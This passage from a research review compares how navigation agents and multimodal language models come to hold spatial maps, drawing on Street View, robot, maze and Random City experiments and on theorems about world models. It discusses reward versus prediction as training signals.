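With landmarks, the agents earned 623 to 655 for practised goals, so their reward fell sharply as the squares grew. They still took a similar number of steps to cover half the distance to an unpractised goal, whatever the size of the squares. The researchers conclude that the agents headed for roughly the right area and had trouble only on the final approach. Some of the large squares contained several landmarks, so goals near them produced descriptions unlike any in training. Coordinates avoid this problem because a removed square lies between values the agent has practised, which may explain the much better results in 2019.

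An agent that had memorised a separate route to every goal would fail this test. The agents must have learned a more general relation between the views in a region and the goal's location, but this relation could be quite simple. An agent could estimate its own coordinates from the photographs, compare them with the goal's, and take the street that leads most directly towards it. In a regular street grid, this would work well even if the agent had no record of which streets connect.

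Closing a road would separate these explanations better, but Mirowski and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Reading position from the memory

In 2018, Mirowski and colleagues also trained small non-linear decoders on the local pathway's 256 units. One predicted which 100 m square the agent was in, another predicted which square the goal was in, and a third predicted the goal's direction relative to the agent's heading.

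The researchers show three trips to St Paul's Cathedral in London on which the agent's decoded positions roughly follow its route, but they don't report the decoder's accuracy. Decoding the goal's location shows little, since the pathway receives it as an input. The researchers used the third decoder to test their idea that this pathway computes relative directions. Its average error was about 60°, compared with 90° for random guessing. They conclude that direction is partly decodable but that the units don't represent space as a regular coordinate system.

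The decoder may have been trained to predict the wrong direction. To choose a move, the agent needs the direction of the next street, which may lead well away from the straight line to the goal. Even so, the results show only that the agents navigate competently and that their memory contains some information about position. Nobody decoded a street plan from it, and the paper reports no control with an untrained network.

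In *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal*, Bruce, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2018) found clearer information about position in a similar agent. They drove a robot once through a university campus, including seven floors of two buildings, and recorded its camera images. From these they built a graph of 2,099 places about 1 m apart, covering more than 2 km of paths. The agent practised on this graph, with a photograph of the goal and a reward only on arrival.

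They then trained a linear classifier to identify the agent's current place from its LSTM. The classifier picked the right place out of 2,099 about 60% of the time, although the agent had not been trained to predict its position. Part of this accuracy could come from the current image alone, but the classifier's uncertainty fell over the first steps of an episode. This suggests that the LSTM combines evidence from successive views to work out the current place in an environment already encoded in the agent's weights.

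Three weeks after the recording, Bruce and colleagues tested the agent on the real robot, with a person carrying out its commands. It reached the goal in 10 of 11 trials. In the other, it went back and forth along the same path for 1 km. In the ten successful trials, the median ratio of the robot's path length to the shortest path length was 2.42, which the paper calls the average, and the mean was 3.1. On the recorded images, the agent's paths for the same trips were 1.14 times the shortest length. The classifier was also much less certain on the robot, so changes in light, weather and passers-by probably made it harder for the agent to recognise where it was.

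### Language models with prior knowledge of cities

More recent work uses multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. These models have already learned about many cities from the web, so they can start without practising in the streets. Dalal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?*, gave such models a named destination and Street View images of the streets at each intersection, but not a map or their position. The test used 100 routes in each of four cities. The routes were about 2 km long and required 44 to 80 decisions on average.

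In the full version, the model also writes down the destination's location, its own estimated location and walking directions between the two. It keeps short notes, a list of its past choices and a record of what it did on earlier visits to the same intersection. The results for GPT-5 were:

| City | Success, basic version | Success, full version | SPL, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 54% | 94% | 71% |
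| Vienna | 11% | 56% | 23% |
| Tokyo | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| São Paulo | 7% | 29% | 13% |

In New York, the researchers tested an older model, GPT-4.1, adding the parts of the full version one by one. The notes and records raised its success rate from 15% to 35%. Writing down the destination's address raised it to 66%, and the complete set of written locations and directions raised it to 92%. An earlier method, *Perceive, Reflect, and Plan* (2024), which uses recognisable landmarks to estimate the goal's direction and distance, reached 39% with the same model.

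Most of the improvement came from getting the model to use what it already knew. As with the courier agents, that knowledge is in the weights, but it comes from text and images on the web, not from reward for navigation. The experiment doesn't show how much the models know about the layout of the streets, because New York has a regular grid and an agent that can read its many street signs can often work out which way to go from the street numbers. Dalal and colleagues report that complex Japanese signs made it harder for the models to locate themselves in Tokyo.

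Some researchers have trained such models on street views with reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), however, the model follows a list of written directions, so it doesn't need to know or remember the city.

The models did much worse in *360CityArena*, a test by Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues (2026) that uses 360° videos of 85 streets in Tokyo's Akihabara district. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 17.1% across seven kinds of task, while people familiar with the district scored 77.3%. The models normally received a map marked with their location, but it didn't reliably help. GPT-5 found 24% of the landmarks described in words without the map and 16% with it. It answered 48% of questions about how landmarks were arranged without the map and 32% with it. Each figure comes from only 25 tasks, so the differences are two and four tasks. Watanabe and colleagues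 suggest that the models have trouble matching the map to the video.

Systems intended for real streets often rely on outside information about position or routes. The agent in *CityWalker* (2024), for example, receives its GPS position and a series of nearby waypoints from a navigation service. The service plans the route, and the agent has to get safely from one waypoint to the next.

Models released in 2026 still struggle to plan a route themselves, even when given a map. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a detailed 3D copy of Hong Kong, giving them an interactive map that showed their current location. On short trips to a visible destination, the best model succeeded 81.3% of the time. On trips across several streets, no model succeeded more than 5% of the time, although people had completed every trip within the same 150-step limit. More than half of the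 long trips ended closer to the goal than they began, so the models often set off in a useful direction but couldn't complete the route.

Ju and colleagues also closed a road during some trips, told the model about the closure and marked it on the map. Claude Opus 5 avoided the closed road most often, in 46.7% of trips, but reached the goal in none of them.

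## Reward and prediction as sources of spatial maps

The courier agents learned their cities from reward, whereas language models learn most of what they know about cities by predicting text. Prediction can also train the memory of a navigation agent. With reward, training searches for network weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount for delay. With prediction, it searches for weights that achieve

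$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t,k} \log p_\theta(o_{t+k} \mid h_t,\, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1})\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory at step $t$, the $a$'s are the actions that follow, and $o_{t+k}$ is what the agent observes $k$ steps later. The error is low if the network gave $o_{t+k}$ a high probability.

Suppose a sighted agent is walking down a corridor to a goal straight ahead. It passes an open door and sees a red sofa in the room behind it. The room doesn't affect the agent's remaining moves, so remembering it neither raises nor lowers the agent's reward. Other information can therefore overwrite that memory without reducing the reward.

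Now suppose the network is trained to predict camera images, and at 6 m the agent turns round and walks back to the door. The network might give the sofa a probability of 0.9 if its memory still contains information about the room, for an error of $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.11, but a probability of only 0.1 if that information is lost, for an error of 2.30. Training therefore favours weights that keep information about the room in memory.

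The contrast between reward and prediction depends on the task and on the agent's behaviour. Reward would also favour remembering the room if later goals lay inside it, and prediction would not favour remembering it if the agent never turned back. Prediction also favours remembering the sofa's colour, which may be useless for navigation. The blind agent appears to forget excursions, as one would expect if reward shapes its memory, since it never has to return to them.

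### Predicting many steps ahead

In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) tested whether prediction can put a map into the memory of a network that receives only camera images and its own actions. Training works in four steps:

1. A recurrent network updates its memory with each image and action.
2. At random moments, a second recurrent network starts from a copy of this memory and runs forward. It receives the agent's later actions but none of the later images.
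3. After a number of steps, a generative model uses the second network's state to assign a probability to the image that the agent actually saw.
4. The error passes back through the second network and changes how the first one forms its memory.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \sum_k \log p\left(x_{t_i+k} \mid s_{t_i}^{k}\right)$$

where $x_{t_i+k}$ is the true image and $s_{t_i}^{k}$ is the second network's state $k$ steps after starting at $t_i$. The researchers typically used six starting points per trajectory and two future images for each.

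Predicting several steps ahead makes older information matter, because the camera may by then point at something it last recorded long ago. The last few images almost determine the next one, so the error in one-step prediction hardly depends on anything older. In principle, one-step prediction would still be enough if it were perfect everywhere. The probability of a whole sequence of images is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a memory that supported such prediction would contain all the information the past provides about the future.

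For the main test, Gregor and colleagues built Random City, a flat area with a random number of coloured boxes placed at random at the start of each episode. A scripted walker moved between random points, so there was no reward. The researchers then trained decoders on the memory to recover the walker's position and a top-down picture of the city.

New buildings appeared on the decoded picture as they came into view and stayed there after they were out of sight. This is better evidence of a remembered layout than the blind agent's decoded floor plans, because a decoder trained on houses can fill in the far wall of a corridor but can't predict the position of a randomly placed building. The city also changed in every episode, so the network couldn't have stored the layout in its weights. However, the memory might still hold a list of sightings that the decoder arranges into a map.

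Gregor and colleagues compared three kinds of predictive model. The generative model assigns probabilities to possible images, the deterministic model produces a single image, and the contrastive model only has to distinguish the true future image from others. Position and layout became easier to decode as the models predicted further ahead, up to a point. The contrastive model gave the most accurate positions but poor maps. The researchers suggest that knowing position precisely is enough to tell moments within an episode apart, and that cities differ enough for the network to tell them apart without a map.

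The generative model produced the best maps and gained most from longer predictions. Its mean squared error on the map was about 117 when it predicted up to 12 steps ahead and had an added memory module that merges new information with old. A contrastive model that predicted one step ahead had an error of about 160. The two models differed in loss, prediction length and memory, so the 27% reduction in error doesn't measure the effect of any one of these changes.

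A module that stores a separate record of every step gave worse maps than the merging module, although it discards nothing. Gregor and colleagues conclude that a useful memory has to be compact and easy to read as well as complete.

### Adding prediction to a rewarded agent

The researchers then used reward to train agents in DeepMind Lab, a simulator of 3D mazes. They trained an LSTM agent and one that also had the step-by-step memory module, each with and without the generative loss. Both kinds of agent learned from less experience with the loss, and their scores varied less. The loss also helped an LSTM agent on four tasks in which it had to reach food, in some cases by building towers or stairs. Adding the loss slowed training by only 20–40%.

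These results show that prediction helps an agent earn reward, but they don't establish that it does so by giving the agent a map. In DeepMind Lab, longer predictions did not lead to higher scores. The researchers point out that fixed features on the horizon may let an agent find the goal without a map. The prediction loss could also help by teaching the network to process images, as other auxiliary losses do, including the depth and revisit losses of the earlier maze agents.

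Training the memory by reward and prediction together also made a map harder to form or decode. Gregor and colleagues couldn't tell whether reward interfered with the map or the memory's format kept changing faster than the decoder could adapt. In a larger random landscape, where the agent earned reward for collecting blocks, the decoder recovered a rough map, but areas the agent hadn't seen for a while gradually faded from it.

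### Prediction in a place that never changes

Random City tests what a network can learn about a new place within an episode. Gornet and Thomson's *Automated mapping of virtual environments with visual predictive coding* (2023; journal version 2024) studied prediction without reward in a single environment. According to *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026), they trained a network to predict the next view in this small, fixed environment, and the network's position could then be worked out from its internal states.

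The success of one-step prediction here can be reconciled with Gregor and colleagues' argument, because the environment was fixed. Over many visits, training can store in the weights which view follows which, so the network then needs only to recognise where it is. Gregor and colleagues accept that next-image prediction may be sufficient for encoding position and heading. The result is good evidence that spatial structure can emerge without reward, but such a network, like the agents trained in a single building, doesn't have to learn a layout during an episode.

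The choice of target matters too. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo et al., 2025) describes a network that predicts an agent's future position and heading from its velocity. The paper reports that grid-like units emerge in this network "without any explicit spatial supervision", but the target is itself spatial.

### How exploration changes a predictive map

A predictive network can only learn from what the agent observes, and reward affects where the agent goes. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues isolated this effect in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026). Their agent moves through a tree-shaped maze with 127 junctions and end points and a reward at one end point. A recurrent network receives the agent's current place and intended action, and predicts the next place and the chance of reward.

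In exploratory mode, the agent chooses the action expected to most reduce the network's uncertainty. At each exploratory step, it switches with probability $p$ to a reward-driven mode, in which it heads for the place where it expects reward. After reaching the reward, it must explore for at least seven steps. The network and its loss are the same for every $p$.

The more often agents pursued reward, the less of the maze they visited and the worse they predicted its connections. Agents reached the reward fastest when $p$ was about 0.025 to 0.05. Agents that only explored had no preference for returning to the reward. Strongly reward-driven agents often followed an inaccurate estimate of its location and saw too little of the maze to correct it.

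Exploration also made the network's internal states more orderly. Moving deeper into the maze corresponded more closely to moving in one direction through the space of states, and movements towards and away from the entrance formed separate groups. Paths through this space were also more direct, as measured by

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \lVert z_{\ell+1} - z_\ell \rVert}{\lVert z_L - z_1 \rVert}$$

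where $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are the states along a path. A straight line scores 1, and a longer way round between the same two states scores more.

The network receives its current place as an input, so this experiment tests how it arranges places rather than whether it can infer its location. The maze also never changes. But the result still matters for any comparison between reward and prediction, because an agent that pursues reward may end up with a poor map even if prediction trains its memory. The result also fits O'Keefe's view that animals build maps out of curiosity.

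Shilova and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the recorded paths of real mice, one network per mouse. They measured how widely each mouse explored by

$$E = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log 127}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of visits to place $i$. A mouse that visited all 127 places equally would score 1, and one that divided its time equally among eight would score 0.43. Mice that explored more produced more orderly networks. The researchers call this an association, since they didn't control how the mice behaved, and the networks are models of the mice's experience rather than recordings from their brains.

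### Place fields from reward

Reward can also produce units that respond to particular places. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent to find an invisible goal in a fixed maze of 19 × 19 tiles, with the goal always in the same place and the starting point varied. The agent had no prediction loss and no position sensor, but many of its units developed place fields, meaning that each became active mainly in one area.

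The structure of the memory accounts for much of this result. A previously trained vision network processes each image, and a trainable layer reduces its output to 16 features, each active only about 2.5% of the time. The memory is a set of 16 sequences that shift by one position at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = S x_t + J u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the current value of a feature, $J$ writes it into the first eight positions of that feature's sequence, and $S$ shifts the sequence by one position. Each sequence has 71 positions. If a feature responds to a distinctive corner, its activity is in positions 21 to 28 after 20 shifts and is gone after 71. Lin and colleagues fixed $J$ and $S$ in advance and used reward to train only the layer that produces the features and the layers that read the sequences.

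A unit in position 28 is therefore active a fixed time after the agent saw the corner. If the agent usually walks the same way from there, the unit will also be active in a particular place. The researchers say that activity late in a sequence remains informative only if the agent settles into habitual paths. Reward helped create the place fields by training the features and making the paths regular, but the timing was built in.

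Lin and colleagues also replaced the sequences with other kinds of memory. With dense input, they removed the step that kept the features mostly inactive.

| Memory | Success rate, sparse input | Success rate, dense input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | 86% | 71% |
| Fixed random recurrent network | 51% | 78% |
| Trained LSTM | 56% | 93% |

The most successful agent was an LSTM whose units had no localized place fields, so reward alone doesn't guarantee place fields. The sparse comparison favours the sequences somewhat, because the researchers matched the number of trainable weights rather than the size of the memory. The LSTM had about 137 units and the sequences had 1,136 positions.

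To test whether the agent used its spatial units, Lin and colleagues scrambled the outgoing weights of 32 units in a layer that reads the sequences. Scrambling the weights of the units that carried the most information about place lowered the success rate by 4.9% and lengthened the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Doing the same to the least informative units did not hurt performance. But the measure of spatial information rises with a unit's overall activity, so the least informative units may have been almost inactive.

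The agent needed about 50 million more frames of training when the goal moved and about 150 million in a new maze. Much of its knowledge of the layout was evidently stored in its weights. The experiment shows that reward can shape a spatial code, but not that reward teaches an agent to map a new maze during an episode.

### Training a memory for a blind user

Bono and colleagues' method, in which blind agents navigate with a sighted agent's memory, lies between reward and prediction. The memory only has to contain what a blind agent needs to avoid obstacles and reach nearby points, and the sighted agent doesn't have to predict images or draw a map.

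Bono and colleagues compared several kinds of training, each lasting 50 million steps and followed by another 50 million steps with reward only. "Imitation" means learning to copy shortest paths.

| First 50 million steps | Success rate | Success rate with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Imitation on long trips | 92.0% | 76.0% |
| Imitation on long trips, plus drawing a map | 94.9% | 76.7% |
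| Imitation on long and short trips | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Imitation on long trips, with blind agents on short trips | 95.5% | 90.9% |

The fourth row is a control in which the sighted agent makes the short trips itself. With noise, its success rate is 15 points higher than that of the agent trained by reward alone, and using blind agents adds only 1.3 points. The control's SPL with noise is slightly higher than that of the agent trained with blind agents, at 74.0% compared with 73.3%. Most of the improvement in navigation therefore comes from imitation on a wider range of trips. On a real robot, the agent trained with blind agents succeeded in 9 of 11 trips, the control in 8 and the reward-only agent in 5. Eleven trips are too few to tell whether the first two agents differ.

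The two agents differ much more in what a decoder can recover from their memories. Floor plans decoded from the control's memory contained a path to only 13.2% of the places reachable in the real building, compared with 66.5% for the agent trained with blind agents. Yet the two navigated almost equally well, so an agent can succeed without a map that a decoder can read. The control may have recorded positions less because its memory carried over unchanged whenever the simulator moved it back from the end of a short trip.

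This signal also uses more outside information than either image prediction or reward. The simulator computes shortest paths from its floor plan and supplies the correct move at each step, whereas image prediction needs only the agent's own recorded experience.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

To attribute a map to the training signal, researchers have to give the same network the same experience and change only the signal. Xu and Barak (2020) came close to this in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*. They trained recurrent networks on random walks in a square arena, where each network sensed only the eight cells around it. Some networks learned mainly to output their position, and others mainly to output which wall they had last touched. Xu and Barak then used reward to train only the output weights.

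Networks trained on position did better with randomly placed obstacles, and those trained on walls did better in a stretched arena. The first-stage target thus determined whether the network represented distances or the relations between landmarks. But the researchers supplied both targets as labels, and reward never changed the memory, so this isn't a comparison of reward with prediction.

| Comparison | Same memory network | Same experience | What varied |
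|---|---|---|---|
| Gregor and colleagues, Random City | Yes, among the LSTM versions | Yes | Kind and length of prediction |
| Gregor and colleagues, rewarded agents | Yes | No, each agent collected its own | Whether prediction was added to reward |
| Shilova and colleagues | Yes | No, by design | Amount of exploration |
| Lin and colleagues | No | No | Kind of memory, always with reward |
| Bono and colleagues | Yes | Same number of steps, but different trips | Reward, imitation or use by blind agents |
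| Xu and Barak | Yes | Similar random walks | Target in the first stage |

None of these experiments compares the maps produced by reward alone and by prediction alone. The blind agent would suit this comparison because its actions determine its next position on open floor, so predicting its later positions largely means predicting where walls will stop it. Researchers could record the agent's trips, train a new LSTM of the same size to predict later positions from its own memory and the recorded actions, and fit the same map decoder to both networks' memories. If the predictive network's maps were much better, reward would be the less effective source of maps, at least for this agent.

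### Must a capable agent have a model?

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approaches the question without comparing training signals. It concerns any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, however it was trained. A world model here means an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem assumes that:

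- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the complete state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way in the same situation.
- The agent can pursue any goal made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in order, including goals with alternatives. Its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

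Anyone who can observe how the agent acts when given different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2 P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7, a perfect agent and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.065. It shrinks as the agent becomes able to pursue longer goals.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door in the corridor opens on 70% of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, the agent should choose "more than", which has a 65% chance of being right. When $k$ is 7, it should choose "at most", which has a 62% chance. The agent's choice changes at 7 out of 10, which reveals the door's probability of opening. An agent that ignored this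 probability would fail too often.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the outcome of its next action does not need such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a model with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

PointGoal agents don't meet the theorem's assumptions. They learn to reach single points, not to satisfy sequences of conditions with alternatives, and in a new building they don't observe the complete state. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), when an agent isn't competent across the required goals, a different model can fit the same behaviour. Real agents tend to be near-optimal only at certain important points, such as bottlenecks.

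However, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports that a few goals can be enough in practice. It recovers an accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm from a model-free agent trained on only four target positions. Agents that performed better also tended to yield better models.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals in this proof refer to the true state of the world, and after its first action the best agent can move at random until it succeeds, so it needs to know the probabilities but not where it is. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if there is a penalty for taking time, as there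 is for navigation agents.

Where the theorem applies, it shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that the agent's recurrent memory contains a map, because in a fixed environment the information can be in the weights. Richens and colleagues also don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly argues that a separate theorem about memory is needed when an agent has to infer its situation from its own experience.

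*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent does well on average at suitable either-or goals, its memory must distinguish between past experiences that lead to different predictions. Suppose an agent's memory is the same whether it found a side door open or locked. If a later goal requires it to bet on whether it can get through that door, it will bet the same way in both cases and lose in one. PointGoal training requires such bets only about walls and doors that could affect the route to the goal, so the result gives no reason to expect a memory of the rest of the building.
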